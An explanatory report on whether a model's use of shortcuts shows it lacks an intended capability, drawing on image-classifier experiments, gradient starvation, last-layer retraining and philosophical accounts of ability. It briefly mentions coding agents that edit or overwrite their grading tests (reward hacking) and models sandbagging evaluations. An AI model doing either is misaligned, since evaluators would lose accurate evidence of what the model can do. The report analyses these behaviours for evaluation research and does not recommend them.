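# Does exploiting a shortcut show that a model lacks the intended capability?

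## The question, and what would count as an answer

An image classifier learns to label pictures from examples that people have already labelled, and training favours whatever rule gets those examples right. Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a rule that detects grass will label most of them correctly, but it can fail when the cow is somewhere else. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), a classifier labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top labels for a cow on a beach did not include "cow". Newer models have the same weakness for some animals. *SpurLens* (2025) measured how far accuracy drops when an animal's usual surroundings are missing. For the model Qwen 3.5, the drop was 14.7 points for a black grouse without grass and zero for an American alligator without trees.

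The beach picture alone does not establish that the classifier cannot recognise cows, though that may well be true. The answer depends largely on what "cannot" means. People also infer that a model cannot do a task because it took a shortcut when they discuss language models that match words between sentences instead of reading them, and coding agents that overwrite the tests that grade their code.

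### Shortcuts and intended solutions

The usual account of shortcuts comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They start with every possible decision rule, meaning every way of getting from an input to an answer. Some of these rules get the training examples right, and fewer also get new test examples from the same source right. Within that smaller group, shortcuts fail on tests that differ systematically from the training data, while the intended solution still works.

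Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: use the shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or the position. The network learned position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance when position no longer predicted the answer. People would have used shape, but nothing in the training data made shape the right choice. Which solution counts as intended, they say, depends on who is judging.

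From here on, this report uses a slightly wider definition that also covers agents. A *shortcut* is a way of scoring well on a task without using the skill that the task's designers meant to require. The *intended solution* is the method the designers had in mind, and it still works when the shortcut is gone. An agent that edits its grader has taken a shortcut in this sense (usually called reward hacking), even though it hasn't learned a misleading image feature.

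Geirhos and colleagues also propose a maxim, adapted from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's 1903 rule about animal behaviour: do not credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning is an adequate explanation of its score. This is good advice about when to withhold credit, but it does not justify declaring the ability absent. Geirhos and colleagues themselves say that deep networks certainly have the potential to solve complex problems. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) warn against giving models too little credit by dismissing a capacity because a model does not exercise it in a recognisably human way.

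### Three meanings of "can"

*Present ability* is what the trained model can do without further training, if it tries. *Elicitable ability* is what it can do after a little extra training, too little to teach the skill from scratch. *Learnability* is whether a new model of the same design would learn the intended solution if it trained without the shortcut.

The star-and-moon network shows how present ability, learnability and elicitable ability differ. It guessed at random once position stopped helping, so it had no present ability to sort the pictures by shape. Suppose someone trained a fresh copy on stars and moons of varying size, scattered all over the image, so that shape was still useful but position and pixel count were not. The copy would very probably learn this simple task. That would establish learnability, but the original network would be no better at shapes than before. To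 test for elicitable ability, one could train the original briefly on a few scattered examples and compare it with an untrained network given the same examples. If the original improved much faster, it had probably learned something about shape during its earlier training.

Present ability implies elicitable ability, and elicitable ability nearly always implies learnability, but the reverse implications do not hold. So a shortcut could, at most, be direct evidence against present ability. The claim that neural networks *cannot* recognise objects by shape is about learnability, and needs a training experiment to support it.

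Sometimes all three are missing. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by distinguishing subtle shades of paint, although a rat's retina supports crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint. When the experimenters controlled for smell, the apparent colour discrimination disappeared, and more training would hardly have restored it, given the rats' retinas. Geirhos and colleagues heard the story by personal communication, and it dates from the early 1990s, so it is more an anecdote than a result. Still, it is a fair illustration of a case where the inference is correct.

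### Performance, competence and trying

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished what a creature knows (its competence) from how it expresses that knowledge under the constraints of a particular occasion (its performance). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines. Infants, for example, know that unsupported objects fall but lack the motor control to act on that knowledge. They drop their toys, yet when psychologists show them a puppet show, they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example for language models, in which a model that cannot answer a test in the required format may still reveal the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

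In those cases, poor performance hides a competence. A shortcut is harder to interpret because the model's score is excellent and would be the same with or without that competence.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) define a model as having a capability, roughly, if it would reliably succeed when it tried. More precisely, there must be some background conditions (a prompt, a way of sampling outputs) under which, across a range of test questions, the model's output is a success if the best explanation for that output is that the model was aiming at the task. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) has since adopted this definition for capability testing in general.

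In this account, "trying" does not require mental effort. Harding and Sharadin propose a two-part behavioural test for it. The output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the evaluator changes something that does not. If a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34 because it is adding, then replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model instructed to answer 57 to every question also gets 23 + 34 right, but it is not adding, and it fails the first part of the test because its answer stays the same when the numbers change.

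Their evaluation procedure then discards every output that was not an attempt at the task, counting it neither for nor against the capability. Applied to shortcuts, this means that runs in which the model detects grass provide no evidence about whether it can recognize cows, so they can't show that it lacks that ability.

That seems slightly too strong. If models that lack a skill take shortcuts more often than models that have it, then taking a shortcut is some evidence that a model lacks the skill, even though the output is not an attempt. Harding and Sharadin also accept that a verdict becomes less reliable as the evaluator discards more outputs. If a model takes the shortcut every time, the evaluator has no outputs left to judge.

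The definition also faces an old objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* gives Keith Lehrer's 1968 version, in which a man has a pathological aversion to small red sweets. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to make that choice, so he is unable to take one even though the conditional is true of him. Harding and Sharadin raise a similar objection to their own view, in which training is so effective that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. It seems right to say that the training removed the ability, yet "it would succeed if it tried" may still be true. A model that took the shortcut under every possible prompt would be in the same position.

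One repair they consider is to ask whether some action *practically available* to the model would lead to success, measuring availability by the probability the model gives to the outputs that make up the action. Another way to handle the case is to train the model a little instead of arguing about the conditional. They grant that if very little training produces the skill, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it. This is the reason to keep elicitable ability as a separate category.

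### Four explanations of shortcut use

Four different things could be true of a model that has taken a shortcut.

1. **It cannot do the task**, and would not have learned to do it from data without the shortcut either. This is the case of the rats and the paint.
2. **It can do the task, but the shortcut is cheaper.** A coding agent might be able to write the function and find it quicker to edit the test. Trained networks also tend to rely on whichever feature is easiest to extract, even when a harder one predicts as well or better, a tendency that researchers call simplicity bias.
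3. **The shortcut stopped it from learning the task.** Training adjusts a network in response to its errors. Once grass accounts for nearly every label, few errors remain to teach it anything about cows. Geirhos and colleagues note that the most common training objective for classifiers encourages networks to stop learning when they have found a simple predictor. They compare this with the blocking effect in animals: once an animal has learned that a flash of light predicts food, it sometimes fails to learn that a second signal predicts food just as well.
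4. **It has a habit.** Shortcuts paid during training, and the model goes on taking them even where the intended solution would be no harder. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls systematic tendencies of this sort propensities, and measures them separately from capabilities.

These explanations can overlap. For instance, a model may use a shortcut out of habit whether or not it has the skill. An observer who sees only the shortcut cannot tell which explanation holds, and they have very different implications. If the shortcut crowded out learning the skill, this model cannot do the task, but models like it probably can. If the shortcut was merely easier, both this model and models like it can do the task.

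### How far a shortcut should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Let "able" mean that the model has the present ability, and "shortcut" that it took the shortcut. Then:

P(able | shortcut) = P(shortcut | able) × P(able) ÷ (P(shortcut | able) × P(able) + P(shortcut | unable) × P(unable))

Here P(able) is the observer's belief that the model is able, before seeing it take the shortcut, and P(shortcut | able) is the rate at which able models take it. Both examples below use invented numbers and start with P(able) at 50%.

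Suppose first that the shortcut takes no effort and nothing marks it as off limits, as with grass in a photograph. Suppose also that 80% of models with the intended capability take it, and 95% of models without it do. In a group with 100 models of each kind, 175 would take the shortcut, and 80 of those would have the capability. Seeing a model take the shortcut therefore lowers the probability that it has the capability only slightly, from 50% to 46%.

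Now suppose that the intended solution is easy for any model that has the skill, and that the instructions forbid the shortcut. Models with the skill take the shortcut 10% of the time, compared with 80% for models without it. Among 100 models of each kind, 90 would take the shortcut, and only 10 of those would have the skill. Seeing a model take the shortcut therefore lowers the probability that it has the skill from 50% to 11%, so people are right to infer here that it probably lacks the skill.

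Seeing a model take the shortcut multiplies the odds that it has the ability by the rate at which able models take the shortcut divided by the rate at which unable models do. That ratio is 0.80 to 0.95, or about 0.84, in the first example and 0.125 in the second. If able and unable models took the shortcut equally often, seeing it would not change the odds. The final confidence also depends on the initial confidence. An observer who was already 90% confident in the ability, say from the model's record on similar tasks, would end at 88% in the first example and 53% in the second.

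Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, applies the same tools to the broader question of when behaviour is evidence of a cognitive capability. Some scientists recommend treating behaviour as no evidence unless some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference. In the terms above, this means assuming by default that the two rates are equal. For shortcuts, we don't need to settle this in the abstract, because we can measure the rates by counting cases in models or tasks where we know by other means whether the ability is present.

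### Removing the shortcut

While a shortcut is available, a high score doesn't show whether a model has the intended capability, because models with and without it both score highly. *Shortcut removal* separates the two groups by changing the data, the environment or the test so that the shortcut no longer works, and then retraining or retesting. Harding and Sharadin describe the general method, which is to look for inputs on which doing the task and doing something that merely coincides with it would produce different outputs. They cite the finding that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions. Its success on those questions was therefore poor evidence of causal reasoning, and new questions would be a better test.

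Testing the existing classifier on photos of cows on beaches tests whether it can recognize them now. Training a new classifier on photos of cows in all kinds of places tests whether the task can be learned. Briefly training the existing classifier further tests whether the ability can be elicited from it. A good result from a retrained model is no evidence that the original could already do the task.

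Success after the shortcut is removed is usually stronger evidence than failure. To continue with invented numbers, start from the 46% belief in the first example, and suppose that 70% of able models and 5% of unable ones pass the altered test. A pass raises belief in the ability to 92%, while a failure lowers it only to 21%. This is because unable models rarely pass, but able ones can fail for many reasons: the altered test may be harder than the old one or just strange, the prompt may be bad, or the model may be sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). Even a good golfer sometimes misses an easy putt, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes in another objection to defining ability by what happens when one tries. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that it is particularly hard to be sure a capability is absent, because success depends so much on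 the choice of examples and the wording of instructions.

The 5% is an assumption, though, and it is wrong if a second shortcut remains after the first is removed. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning, was designed to avoid the shortcuts of earlier tests. Geirhos and colleagues recount that when language models began to do suspiciously well on it, researchers found more shortcuts in it than expected.

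Failure can become strong evidence that a capability is missing once researchers have worked through the other explanations. Firestone gives the example of Nim Chimpsky. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak English, but their vocal tract might be the reason, so researchers raised Nim among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. For machines, Firestone points to experiments in which Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. All nine stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, which people learn from six examples, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. The images were simple and people and networks answered in the same format, which leaves few superficial explanations for the failure. But this is evidence about whether one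 family of networks could learn one relation in 2018, and Firestone notes that a different architecture had since learned it by inefficient brute force.

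## Image classifiers that rely on the easier of two features

Nobody can say exactly how much harder a cow is to learn than the grass in the same photograph. To avoid this problem, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images from an easy part and a hard part, and separately checked how well a network could learn the hard part. Several later groups reused the design to test whether a network that relies on the easy part has learned anything about the hard part.

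### The Dominoes experiment

Each image stacks two small pictures like the halves of a domino, so later researchers call the dataset Dominoes. The top half is a handwritten digit from MNIST, and the bottom half is a colour photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. The training set has 50,000 images, and either half alone is enough, or very nearly enough, to work out the label.

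By convention, the vehicle is the *core feature*, the property that defines the right answer, and the digit is the *spurious feature*, which only correlates with the vehicle in the training data. As with the stars and moons, the designers chose which feature defines the right answer.

Shah and colleagues trained four well-known image networks, all of which reached 100% accuracy. They then replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, which breaks any link between that half and the label. They used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well each network's outputs separated the two classes, where 1.00 is perfect and 0.50 is what guessing would give. All four networks still scored 1.00 with the vehicle halves shuffled, but only 0.50 to 0.53 with the digit halves shuffled.

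When Shah and colleagues trained GoogLeNet, one of the four designs, on the vehicles alone, it reached 95.4% accuracy. So the claim that these networks cannot tell cars from trucks is false if it means that they cannot learn to.

The claim might still be true of the networks trained on both halves. Shuffling the digits shows which feature these networks used, but not what else they had learned. Half of the shuffled images have a digit that matches the wrong class, so a network that gives digits far more weight than vehicles will score close to chance even if it has learned a fair amount about vehicles.

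In another of their experiments, the shortcut lowered the networks' accuracy. They generated points with 50 coordinates, one simple and the rest complex. Separating the classes took a boundary with one straight piece for the simple coordinate and six for each complex one. The simple coordinate could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex coordinate could predict all of them. Networks trained without the simple coordinate reached 100% on new examples. Networks trained with it relied on it alone and got about 95%, even after a search over training settings.

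These networks are a counterexample to the argument, sometimes made, that a network would have used the better method if it had been able to learn it.

### Why training stops at the easy feature

This happens because of how gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a network. For each training example, it computes a loss (a measure of how wrong the output was) and adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the loss, by an amount that depends on how steeply the loss is still falling.

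Suppose the network gives each image a score, positive for "truck" and negative for "car". Let the margin m be the score if the image is a truck and minus the score if it is a car, so that a large positive m means a confident correct answer. The standard loss for two classes, the logistic loss, and its steepness are:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)), steepness = 1 ÷ (1 + e^m)

The steepness is 0.5 at m = 0, where the network is guessing. It falls to 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.018 at m = 4. It depends only on the total margin, not on which feature produced it. Once the digit alone has raised the margin to 4, the image changes the vehicle weights at about one twenty-eighth of the initial rate.

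A toy model illustrates how much the digit can reduce learning about the vehicle. In this model, the digit reaches the network as a signal of +4 or −4 and the vehicle as a signal of +1 or −1, each with a single weight that starts at zero. At every step, the digit's weight grows four times as fast as the vehicle's and multiplies a signal four times as large, so the digit contributes 16 times as much to the margin. When the margin reaches 4, the digit accounts for 3.76 of it and the vehicle for 0.24. Training on the vehicle alone for the same length of time would have brought its contribution to about 1.17, or five times as much.

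Training for longer is a very slow remedy. Raising the margin from 4 to 8 multiplies the total training time by about 50 but only doubles the vehicle's contribution, to 0.47.

Researchers call this effect *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues formally defined one feature as starving another if making the first stronger in the data reduces the trained network's final response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified network with two classes and two features of unequal strength, if the features overlap in the training examples.

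Pezeshki and colleagues also showed this in a small experiment with two classes of points in a plane. In one version, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line barely fitted between the classes, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, other optimisers and the usual techniques against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary. Penalising large output scores instead of large weights did restore it, by stopping the easy feature from driving the margin so high.

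The toy model also shows why a few exceptions in the training data matter so much. When ordinary images have a margin of 4, an image whose digit points to the wrong class has a margin of 0.24 − 3.76, or about −3.5. The steepness there is 0.97, so this image affects the weights as much as 54 ordinary images. If 5% of the training images are exceptions, there are only 19 ordinary images for each one, and the exceptions dominate the training from then on. If there are no exceptions, nothing corrects the network's reliance on the digit.

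Starvation probably explains only part of the reliance on shortcuts. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks trained on clustered data, with most examples in clusters that share the shortcut. They found that the network learns the shortcut first and that the shortcut keeps a larger influence on the output even after training has converged. This was still true when they limited the margin, including with the penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed. They attribute the lasting influence to the spread of examples within each cluster. They found similar patterns in experiments with a standard image network, though their proofs cover only linear networks.

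### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's *predictivity* from its *availability*. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. In Dominoes, the digit and the vehicle have almost the same predictivity, but the digit is much more available. Simplicity and signal size can both make a feature more available.

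To vary reliability and signal strength independently, Hermann and colleagues generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right at most that often. They amplified the shortcut's signal by different amounts. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks preferred the amplified shortcut. When its signal was 64 times as strong as the core feature's, they were biased toward it even though it was right only 85% of the time. Deeper networks had a larger bias.

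Linear models showed relatively little bias in these experiments, but adding a single hidden layer with a standard nonlinearity was enough to create the bias. The toy model above is linear and does favour the stronger signal, but both of its features predict the label perfectly, so it makes no errors that would correct the imbalance.

Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on each image, and the colour of each shape helped predict the label. An 18-layer image network relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when that shape was the less reliable guide. The researchers suggest this may partly explain why classifiers rely on backgrounds, which usually take up more of a photograph than the object does.

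If a shortcut is far more available than the core feature, networks will almost always use it, whether or not they could have learned the core feature. Its use is therefore almost no evidence about whether they could have. In Dominoes, all four designs used the shortcut, and the one that Shah and colleagues report training on vehicles alone classified them well. Shortcut use would be better evidence if the shortcut were as hard to extract as the core feature and less reliable.

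### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) looked for what else the networks had learned. An image classifier has many layers that turn the picture into a list of numbers (the network's internal features), and a last layer that scores each class with a weighted sum of those numbers. A network might compute a good vehicle feature but give it a tiny weight.

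Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on data that contains the shortcut.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and throw the last layer away.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small set of images in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

The third step can only reweight the features that the frozen layers already compute. If accuracy recovers, the information must have been there.

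The test used Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, and the two groups with mismatched backgrounds contain 184 and 56 of the 4,795 images. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handles worst.

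Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%. Retraining the last layer on about 500 balanced images raised it to 92.9%, matching the best specialised methods of the time. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background helps on typical images.

The 500 images are unlikely to have taught the network about birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained all the layers from scratch on the same balanced images, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%. The images were therefore too few to teach the skill on their own, as a test of elicitable ability requires.

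The classifiers could recognise the birds without retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network on a version of Waterbirds with no mismatched images. Its worst-group accuracy on normal test images was 38.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing. When the same birds were shown on a plain grey background, it got 94%, close to the 95.5% achieved by a network trained only on birds against grey. So the first network could already recognise the birds, but the backgrounds were overriding that ability. Consistent with this, its score for a complete image was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

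Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) offer a reason why such a small repair works in *Complexity Matters*. In the networks they trained, some neurons specialised in the spurious feature and others in the core feature, and the two groups stayed largely separate up to the last layer. Retraining that layer mainly worked by reducing the weights on the spurious group. The networks retained the spurious feature even after they had fully learned the core one.

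### Where the ability came from

The Waterbirds result depends heavily on the networks' earlier training on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer to an ImageNet-trained network, with no other training on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.7%. When they started from a randomly initialised network, ordinary training on Waterbirds gave 6.9%, and retraining the last layer raised this only to 53.9%.

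So most of the ability to recognise birds came from the earlier training. The Waterbirds results show that training on shortcut data can leave an existing ability largely intact, and even improve it slightly, while the classifier's answers suggest that the ability is missing. The results are much weaker evidence that a network can acquire an ability while a shortcut is available. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that 4,795 images are very few for learning useful features from scratch.

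Better evidence on that question comes from CelebA, a much larger dataset of celebrity photographs. The task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature because only 1% of the training images show blond men. A network trained only on CelebA had a worst-group accuracy of 39.8%, which rose to 85.0% after last-layer retraining. Features learned from ImageNet alone gave 73.1%. The network trained on CelebA had evidently learned both the shortcut and a good deal about hair colour from the same data.

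The cleanest series of results comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who varied the strength of a colour shortcut step by step. They sorted handwritten digits into five classes and gave each class its own colour in most of the training images. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test images with random colours.

| Training images with the matching colour | Ordinary training | After retraining the last layer |
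|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained on data with no link between colour and class got 94.5% accuracy. As the shortcut became more reliable, accuracy fell by 85 points after ordinary training but by less than 17 after retraining. The drop after ordinary training is much larger than the loss of ability, although some ability is lost when exceptions to the shortcut are very rare or absent.

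### When the shortcut never fails

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Dominoes on networks that started from random weights. The bottom half of each image showed either the digits seven and nine, photographs of coats and dresses, or the cars and trucks. In all three versions, when the top digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a network with a retrained last layer could classify images by the core feature almost as accurately as a network trained on the core feature alone.

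When the match was perfect, all three networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, meaning that they followed the top digit every time it disagreed with the bottom half. Accuracy after retraining depended on the version, and the network for sevens and nines reached 99%.

For comparison, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digits alone, so the networks saw no bottom halves until the last layer was fitted. These networks scored 92.5% for sevens and nines, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. The networks trained on complete images with clothing or vehicles did no better. The network trained on complete images with cars and trucks had therefore learned nothing detectable about telling them apart.

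I find this the most informative comparison in the literature on classifiers.

Two networks followed the top digit every time and made exactly the same errors. Yet one could distinguish sevens from nines almost perfectly after a small repair, while the other classified vehicles at close to chance accuracy. An observer could not have told which network was which from their use of the shortcut.

Recent theory supports the idea that a perfect shortcut is a special case. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a task in which the core feature is whether two inputs differ, so neither input is useful alone. The data also contains a simpler spurious feature that a linear boundary can exploit. In a two-layer network, the spurious feature eventually suppresses the core feature, and the paper proves that the spurious feature always dominates when its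 correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

A failure after last-layer retraining is also weaker evidence than a success, because a network may compute a feature in an earlier layer even if the feature seems to be missing from the last one. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. When they fitted the new classifier to features from all the layers, worst-group accuracy improved significantly on several standard datasets.

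### Noisy labels and forgotten features

In the Dominoes and Waterbirds experiments above, the core feature always matched the label. Real labels contain mistakes, and Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, showed that this can reverse the result. They call the mismatch between a feature and the training labels that feature's noise. In their simplified linear model, the training loss is lowest when the core feature gets this share of the weight:

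share = (spurious noise)² ÷ ((core noise)² + (spurious noise)²)

Noise here means standard deviation. The core feature gets half of the weight if both features are equally noisy, and one fifth if it is twice as noisy as the spurious feature. The new last layer then has to amplify a weak core feature, which also amplifies the spurious signal mixed in with it.

Ye and colleagues flipped labels in Waterbirds, where the background disagrees with the bird in 5% of training images. With no flipped labels, worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining was 95.0%. It fell to 87.6% when they flipped enough labels that the bird disagreed with the label 10% of the time. That was 5.5 points below the accuracy with the ImageNet features before any training on Waterbirds, so the training had damaged an ability the network started with. On Dominoes, the effect of training ranged from a gain of 6.7 points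 to a loss of 12, depending on which half of the image was noisier.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured where in the network this kind of damage occurs. They trained pairs of networks side by side, one on clean images and one on images with a shortcut, then tested hybrids in which some layers learned from clean data and the others from shortcut data. If the early layers learn from shortcut data and the later layers from clean data, any extra error must come from core features the early layers failed to pass on. They call this forgetting, although the term also covers features the network never learned.

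In one experiment, each CIFAR-10 photograph had a small digit blended into its corner, and the digit matched the class in 127 of every 128 training images. Training on these images raised the VGG-11 network's error rate on clean test images from 7.2% to 52.4%. Training only the last layer on clean data would have removed about three quarters of the increase. The remaining 11 or so percentage points came from earlier layers, mostly those just before the last.

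Across three datasets and four network designs, the last layer accounted for between 67% and 88% of the increase in error when the shortcut was this common. That fits well with the success of last-layer retraining. Most of the added error comes from how the network weighs its features, but typically between roughly an eighth and a third comes from a loss in the features, which retraining the last layer does not repair.

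### Abilities that arrive late

All of these measurements describe a network at one point in its training. Qiu and colleagues followed networks over time, using artificial tasks in which they could set the difficulty of each feature. Networks learned the core feature later when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. The delay was small until the correlation passed a threshold, then grew sharply. Even when the spurious feature agreed with the core feature 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. These networks had an unlimited supply of fresh examples, and with limited data the delay led to worse final performance.

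The training method also affects which feature a network relies on. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found that a network trained on coloured digits learned colour almost immediately and the digit's class only later. Computing each update from a smaller batch of examples reduced the network's reliance on colour. Similarly, in their theory, updates computed from the whole dataset favour the shortcut, while updates from small batches favour the core feature. The theory assumes that separate parts of the network for the two features have already formed.

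Longer training does not always help. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports a training run of 256 passes through a Dominoes dataset in which the digit always matched the photograph. Accuracy on images that broke this pattern did not improve in the later stages. The toy model predicts this result when the training data contain no exceptions.

In *grokking*, a network memorises its training examples first and learns the general rule much later in the same run. Power and colleagues described this in 2022 in small networks trained on tables of modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of a clock face) with some entries missing. In their best-known example, the network could reproduce the entries it had seen within about a thousand training steps, but took close to a million to fill in the missing ones correctly. Memorising is also a shortcut, because it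 gives perfect scores on the training entries without the rule. A test after ten thousand steps would have correctly shown that the network could not yet do the task, even though more training on the same data would later enable it to.

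## Texture and shape in object recognition

Researchers built the shortcuts into the Dominoes and Waterbirds images, but ordinary photographs can contain shortcuts that nobody planned, such as surface texture. A model might be able to recognise an elephant from either its wrinkled grey skin or its outline. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), long the standard design for image recognition, were usually thought to detect edges in their early layers and assemble them into parts and then whole objects in later layers. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this account against the possibility that CNNs mostly recognise textures.

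### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos et al. (2019) used style transfer, which applies the texture of one image to another, to make about 1,200 images whose shape and texture belong to different categories. One has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Ten people and four CNNs trained on ImageNet sorted the images into 16 categories.

Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The answers of ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, matched the shape 22.1% of the time and the texture 77.9%. The other three networks' answers matched the shape between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time.

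As with the shuffled digits in Dominoes, these figures measure only which cue determines the answer when the two disagree. People rarely chose the texture, yet they named nearly all of the plain texture pictures correctly.

Other tests in the study give more direct evidence of a weakness. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on line drawings. But the networks had trained only on photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that CNNs perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of image, so these failures could have more than one cause.

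### Repainting ImageNet

To remove the shortcut, they repainted each ImageNet picture in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, a lemur roughly keeps its outline, but its fur becomes brushstrokes. Because the painting was picked at random, the brushstrokes do not help predict the label.

The scores here are top-5 accuracy, which is how often the right class is among the network's five best guesses. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so random guessing would score 0.5%. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary images scored 92.9% on ordinary images and 16.4% on repainted ones. From these results alone, one might conclude that CNNs cannot recognise objects without their usual textures.

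Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same architecture on the repainted images. The new network scored 79.0% on new repainted images and 82.6% on ordinary photographs. On the images with conflicting cues, the share of shape choices rose from 22% to 81%. The first network's low score of 16.4% therefore came from its training images, since the same architecture could do far better. They suggest that a CNN may learn little besides texture if texture is enough for the task.

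This is not quite a clean test of learnability, because the second network had already been trained on ordinary ImageNet. That starting point gave better results than random weights, so it was used throughout. The network then made 60 passes through the repainted images, which is far too much training to count as eliciting an existing ability. But the test doesn't show how well a network starting from random weights would have done.

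### Networks that see only small patches

ResNet-50 may instead have reached 79.0% by learning some small-scale cue that survived the repainting, without learning anything about overall shape. A network that can learn small-scale cues but cannot use overall shape would be a useful control.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, had built such networks, which they call BagNets. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with many of its filters shrunk to a single pixel, so that each final feature depends on one square patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. The network scores each patch separately for every class, then averages each class's scores over the image.

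The average does not depend on where the patches are. A BagNet would find more evidence for "bicycle" in five unconnected wheels than in a photograph of a bicycle. Even so, BagNets do fairly well on ordinary ImageNet, partly by using cues few people would think of. Brendel and Bethge found that their networks often identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

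Geirhos and colleagues put BagNets through the same training as ResNet-50, again starting from networks trained on ordinary images. The table gives top-5 accuracy.

| Network | Trained on ordinary, tested on ordinary | Trained on ordinary, tested on repainted | Trained on repainted, tested on repainted | Trained on repainted, tested on ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (no patch limit) | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
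| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

All four networks did badly when the textures changed. ResNet-50 lost 76.5 points and the BagNet with the smallest patches lost 68.6, so the size of the drop would have been a poor guide to which network could learn to do better. However, ResNet-50 kept a larger fraction of its original score (18%, against 5% or less for the BagNets), which might have been a clue.

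After training on repainted images, ResNet-50 recovered 82% of the points it had lost. The BagNets recovered 54%, 34% and 13% of theirs, in order of decreasing patch size.

The 9-pixel BagNet's score on ordinary photographs fell from 70.0% with its starting weights to 10.9% after this training. Presumably the training removed its reliance on texture, and a 9-pixel patch contained little else to learn from.

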